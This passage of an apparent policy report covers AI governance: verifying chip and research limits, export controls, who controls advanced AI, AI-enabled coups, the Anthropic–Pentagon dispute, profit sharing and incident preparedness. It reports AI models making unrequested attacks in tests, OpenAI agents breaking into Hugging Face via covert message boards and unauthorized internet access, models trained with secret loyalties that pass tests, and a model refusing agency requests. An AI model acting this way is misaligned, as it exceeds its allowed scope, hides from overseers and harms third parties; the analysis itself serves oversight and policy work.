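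Inspectors can also compare a data centre's computing capacity with the work its operator declares. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If the operator declares 180,000 for an approved training run and 90,000 for serving customers, the missing 30,000 are equivalent to 1,000 chips working all month. Some of that will be idle time, which power meters can help to confirm. To check that the declared work is genuine, inspectors can repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Measurement errors matter more at bigger sites, because an error of 5% at a site with 100,000 chips amounts to the work of 5,000 chips.

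Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it does, for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
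| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Can work with existing chips | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
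| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | May need no cooperation | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

They call these layers largely independent and think that any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Combining layers makes detection much more likely if they are independent. In Gan's model of a pause, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%. Two independent layers that each catch 18% of violations would be enough, since 1 − 0.82<sup>2</sup> is about 33%. But whistleblowing and interviews can fail together, because a small, loyal team may neither report a violation nor admit to one. A regime that relied on people alone would therefore be weaker than one with the same number of independent layers.

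It will probably be possible to get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but their evidence comes from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

Marsh wants the government to fund a package of equipment that makes a data centre inference-only, so that it can run models from an approved list but not train new ones. If the only way to be sure that a data centre isn't training a model is to unplug it, its owner loses its main source of revenue and will lobby hard against any deal. Engineers would first try the package in small American data centres. Once it worked, regulators could require new data centres to be able to install it quickly. A deal would also need an agency with a few thousand vetted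 installers and auditors, whom the government would have to train in advance.

### Verifying limits on research

Scher, who led the writing of the MIRI draft, looks at how governments could verify the draft's ban on research that advances general AI. Counting chips helps less here because such research can require few chips. He cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half the methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that number without monitoring. Researchers do need more chips to test whether an idea works on a large scale, and many ideas don't.

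Scher lists 28 mechanisms, sorts them by target and ranks them within each group by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits.

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models |
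| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can automate research | Keeping algorithms and data secret |

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scheme for AI could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

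Scher prefers automatic checks for declared organisations. An AI system would read a company's code and report only apparent violations to inspectors, who wouldn't need to see the rest. The inspectors would have to be sure that the review took place every time and that the AI reviewer was competent and honest. A review of large training runs would look for undeclared methods. It could prevent a secret project from using its discoveries on the biggest clusters even if inspectors never found the project.

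These mechanisms differ greatly in how intrusive they are. A whistleblower channel barely affects anyone who follows the rules, while monitoring software on researchers' computers affects them all day. Scher also considers making researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices. Polygraph tests are intrusive, and scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Scher warns that a government could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

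Restricting chips to approved models comes last among the chip measures, although it is close to what Marsh wants. Marsh wants to stop data centres from training new models, whereas Scher also has to stop existing models from doing forbidden research. That requires determining which models are incapable of such research, and nobody can do this reliably.

Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. At present, a secret project needs both chips and some of the few people who can advance frontier AI, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Scher still guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls that figure speculative and is unsure how easy verification would be.

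### How long the tools would take to build

The technology for verifying Plan A would take one or two years to develop, according to the plan's summary. The other times below are rough inferences from how much work remains.

| Tool | State in late 2026 | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, intelligence | In use | None, though coverage is incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Ready, with precedents | Months |
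| Domestic chip registry | Needs authority and staff, but no new technology | Under a year |
| Shared US-Chinese registry | Needs an agreement | A year or more after signature |
| Location checks | Prototype | One to two years for new chips |
| Network taps and sensors | Need design, manufacture and testing | One to three years |
| Inference-only refitting | Needs a working design and trained installers | Two to three years |
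| Full verification by the chip | Unsolved problems | Three years or more, then time to replace old chips |

A government that waits for a treaty before starting work on verification would have only the methods at the top of the table when it signed. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals have sometimes agreed to deep cooperation soon after a shock such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so politicians could ask for verification much sooner than engineers can supply it. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot projects with willing companies, and "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack the equipment to find its weaknesses before an adversary does.

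### Do export controls help?

Export controls, which determine who can buy the chips in the first place, are a good example of sign uncertainty.

The argument for export controls is that they exploit a real shortage of advanced chips in China. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), quotes the head of DeepSeek as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and that money never was. The report opposed an order from three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The order would have more than doubled the number of H20s in the country. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China still can't make frontier chips at the scale or quality it needs, and that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the US from taking full advantage of this.

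Marsh lists ways chip controls could backfire. The controls encourage smuggling, and a registry would miss smuggled chips. They also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry, which makes later controls less effective and a later deal harder to verify.

The United States recently decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to be altering China's drive to make its own chips. If so, looser controls won't keep China dependent on American technology. But tighter controls may not be causing the drive either, at least not any longer, because Chinese firms that expect US policy to change again would want their own supply whatever the current rules are.

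Marsh is more hopeful about controls on the machines that make chips because they delay Chinese production, though in the long term they too may push China to develop its own machines. He would also like the United States to allow exports of chips that can confirm their location or support other checks. This seems the best option for anyone unsure whether export controls help or do harm overall, because it produces information about chips whether or not a deal follows.

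### The November 2026 rule

American controls used to leave some doubt about whether a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, announced a rule to stop such rentals. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

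The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the aim is to keep companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. It has two main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or a listed group of countries, which includes China.
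- An exporter also needs a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. Data centres that share work count towards the same total. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only about 39 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the MIRI draft's limit. The rule could therefore prevent a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale cluster while leaving it enough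 computing power for smaller models.

The rule could also help with tracking. Exporters have to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, and a data centre that won't provide enough information counts as a warning sign. A data centre also needs permission if it starts providing restricted access with chips it already has. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which is much of the information a registry needs. But the export rule mainly concerns who the customer is, and it places no limit on what an American or European company can train.

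The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which could weaken any claim that it already had that authority.

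### Pax Silica

Chip controls work poorly when allies sell what the United States withholds. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean describes critics who call the group unfocused and non-binding, and who complain that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

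On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration from the State Department. The signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that they should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. They also plan working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply chain cooperation and security. According to VOA (2026), they say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks.

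The supply chain group could become a place to share records of chip sales, though none of the five proposed groups is specifically about counting chips. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, was due to sign the following week.

Even close partners may find American controls hard to accept. The Bureau announced its rule on the same day that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the declaration. The rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also requires them for the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval.

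China objects to being left out. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. A coalition that controls the supply chain could collect records that a deal with China would need. But if Beijing sees the coalition mainly as a blockade, it has less reason to share its own records.

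### Objections

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website calls Plan A "real-time universal monitoring of all compute" by two governments, and finds this at least as frightening as superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so cheap laptops don't contain one. American rules for makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax are similar, and they haven't produced a police state. Few people noticed when the Trump administration began requiring chip makers in January 2026 to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips.

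This reply is convincing about laptop owners but less so about governments, because Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or Chinese government stop the chips at any time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a tool. The reply also doesn't cover bans on research, which may involve monitoring people as well as machines.

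Companies worry that inspectors will learn their secrets, and governments worry that the inspectors are spies. Better technology could help. For instance, a secure computer could analyse a data centre's records and report only whether the centre complied. But the tools that would protect secrets best are among the least ready, so an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to accept either more intrusive inspections or weaker assurance of compliance.

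A more fundamental difficulty is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. At the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, it falls threefold each year, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 16 in about eight years. At the high end, that would happen in about two. According to its summary, Plan A assumes ten years before compute that nobody can track becomes a feasible route. That looks optimistic unless the agreement also slows the search for better methods. New kinds of hardware could shorten the period further. Chip tracking is therefore a way to gain some years, and the case for it depends on how people use them.

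Military sites may be the hardest to include. Neither government will want foreign inspectors near the computers it uses to plan operations, but an exemption would leave room for a secret training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility at short notice, and members can't refuse. According to Scher, no country has yet used this provision, so nobody knows whether it would work against a great power. A possible compromise is to let each country's armed forces keep a declared number of chips, well below what a frontier training run needs, and have inspectors count the chips without seeing what they are used for. This would limit training but not the military use of finished models, because running them takes few chips.

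## Deciding who controls the use of advanced AI

Chip tracking can limit who trains a powerful model, but somebody still has to decide what the finished model does and for whom. That decision involves four separate powers, although people often treat it as a single question of who controls AI.

| Power | Who mainly holds it today | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| To build a system | Frontier developers | Chip makers, cloud firms, governments that control exports |
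| To set its rules of behaviour | The same developers, through training and terms of use | Large customers; anyone who retrains an open-weight model |
| To grant access to it | Developers, except for open-weight models | Governments, through export controls and informal pressure |
| To take its profits | Shareholders, and suppliers such as Nvidia | Tax authorities |

One company can hold all four powers and still depend on a rival. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then take away much of Anthropic's capacity within months, though it has no say in how Claude, Anthropic's model, behaves. Anthropic's new public shareholders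 share in the profits but have little practical influence over who uses Claude.

### Four ways to organise development

The main designs differ in who holds these powers. The entries below are inferences that assume each design works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Design | Who can stop it | Who could seize it | How fast it moves | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies under law | Each company for itself; courts and regulators with legal powers | An executive or government that captures a leading company, though rivals remain | Fast | Customers and shareholders first |
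| One national project | The president, and Congress if it keeps a veto | Whoever controls the project or the presidency | Unclear | The host country first |
| International project | Member governments, by vote | The host country, or a bloc with enough votes | Slow to start | Members, on terms set by treaty |
| Open weights | Nobody, after release | Nobody exclusively | Abilities spread fast | Anyone with enough chips, including attackers |

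Most of the argument concerns the second design. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones and finds only one fairly clear benefit, which is that Western developers would no longer race each other. Even this benefit may be small, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

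Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time to stop and test. But China could pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project would probably also be bureaucratic, and one set up to beat China would be politically hard to pause.

Security is another reason people give for centralising. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A single project could get that help and have fewer systems to defend. But it would also be the world's most attractive target, so serious attacks might start before its defences were ready. The government could instead give several companies the same protection, or require them to provide it themselves.

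Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems to the public, and it would work more closely with the president than any one of five companies could. Forethought calls its note rough and says nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

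Supporters of a single project can reply that more projects mean more chances of an accident, a point that Forethought's discussion of racing only partly covers. Suppose each project that builds AGI has a 5% chance of disastrously losing control of it. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5% with one project and about 23% with five independent projects (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). These figures overstate the difference if all five use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. A single project in a hurry could also have a much higher chance of disaster than 5%. But anyone who thinks the main danger is an accident, and that one careful project is achievable, has a serious reason to want fewer projects.

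Under one compromise, a single project would train the models, and many companies would adapt them and compete to sell access. Forethought likes the idea but thinks it would be less robust than real competition, since the government could reverse it by changing policy.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise and asks how to make a US government project safer if it happens. She notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president effectively ban frontier training elsewhere by taking the necessary compute, though lawyers dispute this. She proposes seven safety features:

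- **Information escalation.** Technical staff report at regular intervals, when compute rises by a set amount, and when a model shows any ability on a list. They also get a protected way to dissent.
- **Pause protocols.** Staff or leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and work moves to the next stage only after someone makes a positive case that it is safe.
- **Board oversight.** Technical experts, with authority from Congress, approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what a system may do.
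- **Audit and risk monitoring.** The people who estimate the risks are separate from those who manage them.
- **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rivals and prepares for crises, including theft of the weights and a power grab inside the project.
- **A verification project.** It develops ways to check a future treaty.
- **A plan for automated research.** The board sets limits on what AI researchers may do unsupervised.

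Fast warnings seem achievable. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The board is harder to get right. It would work well if the project's leaders wanted to avoid accidents but sometimes got carried away, but much less well if the leaders were themselves the danger, because a president might dismiss or ignore its members. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the project loses its funding if it trains a model without approval. Both depend on Congress and the courts being willing to confront a president who controls the most powerful technology in the country.

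An international project would spread that control among governments. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote and publishes its results. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, allocated votes by investment, and the United States began with about 61% of them. The United States would be unlikely to accept one vote among many in an AGI project, and publishing results as CERN does would spread dangerous methods. Intelsat's rules would be easier for the United States to accept, but they would let a country with a majority of the votes outvote all the others. An international project could also take too long to set up. CERN was first proposed in 1949, and its first accelerator started in 1957.

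Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, although its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished and says the group doesn't plan to continue it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become the world's government in practice without anyone having planned it. The voting rules that the founding members had agreed on for a laboratory would then serve as a constitution for the world.

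### How a few people could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of concentrated power. It develops the worry, which Bostrom and colleagues also raised, that automation could let rulers do without soldiers and officials. Even dictators rely on these people today, according to a summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or work slowly.

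The people best placed to exploit this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* gives three ways it could happen, even in an established democracy:

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state and nobody else. Each replacement can look like a reasonable efficiency, and by the end nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
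2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests. If that model helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. The army may buy the result years later.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few insiders use an unreleased model as a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and nobody outside has anything comparable.

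Davidson and colleagues want developers' published rules for model behaviour, and their contracts with governments, to forbid models from helping with coups. Outside groups would test whether the models follow these rules, and auditors would search the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to work even against a company's own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no individual would command enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues would also avoid concentrating AI development in a single project unless other dangers made it necessary.

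Buying AI systems from several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's systems are enough to carry one out. Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of planting a secret loyalty at any given supplier. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%, which makes the arrangement more dangerous if one is enough for a coup. An army that bought from several suppliers would therefore also have to limit what each supplier's systems could do alone.

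Sceptics can fairly say that all this requires AI that is better than top experts at strategy, weapons and hacking, and armed forces that hand over a lot of authority to it. Both are some way off, and officers have reasons to resist. But checks for secret loyalties take a long time to develop and are needed early. Today, an auditor can compare a model with the records of how people trained it. If several generations of AI systems have trained their successors before anyone checks, those records may be too large for people to follow.

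The rule that models should obey the law is also unclear when both sides in a disputed election claim to be the lawful government. A model would have to choose a side, refuse both or wait for a court. A model that refuses too readily could fail in a real emergency, and the US government has already made that complaint about Claude.

### Wide access and the people it arms

Giving everyone access to advanced AI is the obvious remedy for exclusive access, but many people fear it with good reason. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes free societies as being in a narrow corridor between two failures. The state could use AGI to monitor and control people so effectively that nobody can resist it, or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state can no longer govern. Restricting access makes the first failure more likely, while releasing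 open weights makes the second more likely.

An open-weight model protects against some abuses of power very well. Its developer can't withdraw it, secretly change it or refuse to serve a government's opponents. Researchers can study it without asking permission. However, attackers can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An open-weight model also spreads power less evenly than it seems to. Sixteen H100 chips can run one copy of the best open models, so a company with 100,000 of these chips could run more than 6,000 copies.

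The alternative is tiered access, in which different users get different abilities from the same model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after naming it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full abilities. Later that month, The Next Web reported on AISI's tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This is decent evidence that the underlying abilities are worth restricting, but nobody has measured how many real attacks the restrictions have prevented.

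Restrictions of this kind also lose their value quickly, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, according to AISI. The danger from attackers therefore can't justify keeping the best abilities private for years.

As a side effect, tiered access creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The developer's own staff usually have the most powerful version and the fewest restrictions. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson discusses monitoring and "controlled-use" interfaces, which could let approved people do specific tasks while the system keeps a record. The same controls could apply to executives. The top tier could also include people with different loyalties, such as technical staff working for Congress, the courts and several rival companies. Each restriction could have a review date, after which the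 developer would have to justify it again.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a developer and its most powerful customer disputed who sets the rules for using advanced AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the main record of the dispute and separates the undisputed facts from the arguments.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

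In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

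The Department argues that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the practical case that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made on CNBC in November. He said that many of the Department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model whose terms forbid such work is a risk to the supply chain. The Department also fears that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

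Anthropic replies that Claude is not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, according to the government, Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms.

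Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", with no need for bad intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
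| The Department's procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The different laws explain part of the disagreement. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* sets out the two definitions and says the appeals court distinguished the earlier ruling without rejecting it. The courts also interpreted the same events differently. District judge Rita Lin emphasised that the government had called Anthropic a threat while considering a law that would have treated it as essential, and had kept negotiating with it after the ban. The appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and found that it was, partly because Claude had refused some requests at another agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin had noted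 that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. Another difficulty with the majority's approach is that, if unpredictability is enough, the Department could designate almost any AI supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The majority answered that Anthropic trained Claude with restrictions in mind and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), could in theory send out updates that change it.

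The FASCSA designation remains in force for the Department's contracts, but contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in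 three major cases since 2018.

The Department has the better argument about who should decide on military operations, since a company's executives answer to shareholders and soldiers can't renegotiate terms of use during a battle. But Anthropic has the stronger case on what should happen when the two sides can't agree. Judge Lin accepted that the Department may choose any supplier it likes, and the Department could have protected itself by cancelling the contract. Extending the ban to other companies' work goes further, and it gives every developer reason to expect that restricting use could lose it much more than one customer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into one used against domestic firms whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

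To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse illegal orders and want government contracts to say so, but under this ruling an agency could treat a supplier that insists on such a refusal as a supply chain risk. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by defining which surveillance and which autonomous weapons are lawful, and by requiring military AI to refuse orders to act against Congress, the courts or an election. A statute would also be more legitimate than a company's terms, and it would still apply if the company changed its mind. The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in November can't serve the same purpose because it is unwritten.

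### Sharing the gains

People who never control an AI system may still have a claim on what it earns. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by a company to give away a rising share of its profits if they become enormous by the standards of the whole world economy. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $3 trillion in a year. An illustrative schedule could work like this:

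| Slice of profit | Share given away | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1.08 trillion (up to 1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Remaining $1.8 trillion (in the band from 1% to 10%) | 20% | $360 billion |
| Total | 12.4% of all profit | $370.8 billion |

Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, the payment comes to about $45 each. That is more than most aid programmes have ever provided, but far less than the $40,000 a year in the example by Bostrom and colleagues. A company that made $200 billion would give away only $0.8 billion.

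The clause depends on how a company counts profit. A developer that spends all its revenue on new data centres has no profit to share, however powerful it becomes. This worry is realistic. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion before its stock market debut, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Enforcement is also a worry. A court can order an ordinary company to honour a contract, but a company with profits of $3 trillion would be richer than most governments that might try to make it pay.

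A public stake avoids the first problem, since shares gain value even when a company reinvests everything. Freedom Bunker puts Anthropic's debut value at almost $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $100 billion, or about $290 for each American. But a government with shares loses money when its own regulator delays a model. An independent fund without voting rights, run like Norway's oil fund, would reduce that conflict of interest. The fund would not benefit people in other countries unless the government chose to include them.

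Poorer countries may gain more from access to advanced AI than from payments. Cheap models could help a clinic without a doctor or a school without enough teachers. Intelsat is a precedent: it charged the same rates everywhere, so busy routes helped to pay for quiet ones. But a service that runs in someone else's data centre can stop without notice, for instance when the United States changes its export rules. Open-weight models reduce this risk, and a country that can run a slightly older model on its own chips is less dependent than one that rents the newest. A treaty could combine locally run models with guaranteed access to current ones and a long notice period before any cut-off.

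### What can be settled now

Some of these choices are easy to make before anyone knows who will build AGI, and they will probably never be easier for companies. A developer that doesn't yet know whether it will be the one to build AGI has some reason to accept limits on whoever does.

| Subject | Can be settled now | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Company charters | Who can dismiss the board, and whose consent it takes to change that rule | Who should govern a system more capable than any government |
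| Government contracts | Permitted uses, who settles disputes, and how much notice either side gives | Which military tasks future systems can do reliably |
| Behaviour rules | Publication, including the rules for government and internal versions | How far a model should trust its own view of what is legal |
| Secret loyalties | Approval by two people for changes to training, permanent records, outside audits | Proof that a model has no hidden loyalty |
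| Gains | The formula and the recipients | How much there will be to share |

Contract terms are the most urgent of these, since governments are already buying AI. The Pentagon dispute might have gone better if the original agreement had included a process for settling disagreements about use, with a neutral person to decide quickly and an orderly exit if that failed. Published rules for how models behave come next, but they are useful only if they cover the models that matter most. A company that publishes rules for its public chatbot may still train a different model for the army or for its own research.

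Governments should put off deciding whether to centralise AI development in a single project if they can, because centralising would be hard to undo. Waiting is also risky, because a government that centralises in a panic will do it badly. Congress could prepare by passing oversight rules first, so that any president who created such a project would also have to create an oversight board.

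## Preparing for a serious AI incident

Governments often make AI policy in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September three state lawmakers called the attack "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Australia set up a task force over a different OpenAI breach, and six companies signed the White House accord.

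Political will of this kind arrives suddenly and may not last. Officials who must decide within days can use only the laws, contacts and equipment they already have, and proposals that have already been written. Haste may be one reason the accord has no common audit standard, since nobody had one ready.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to a sudden threat from AI. They point out that governments already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing the details or the likelihood. For AI, they suggest working out what officials would need in an emergency, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly. They also suggest having advisers who can brief national security staff at short notice, particularly on loss of control, which isn't an intuitive danger.

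The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on emergency preparedness, says the US government still has no plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### The Hugging Face attack

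OpenAI had warnings well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some cases of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

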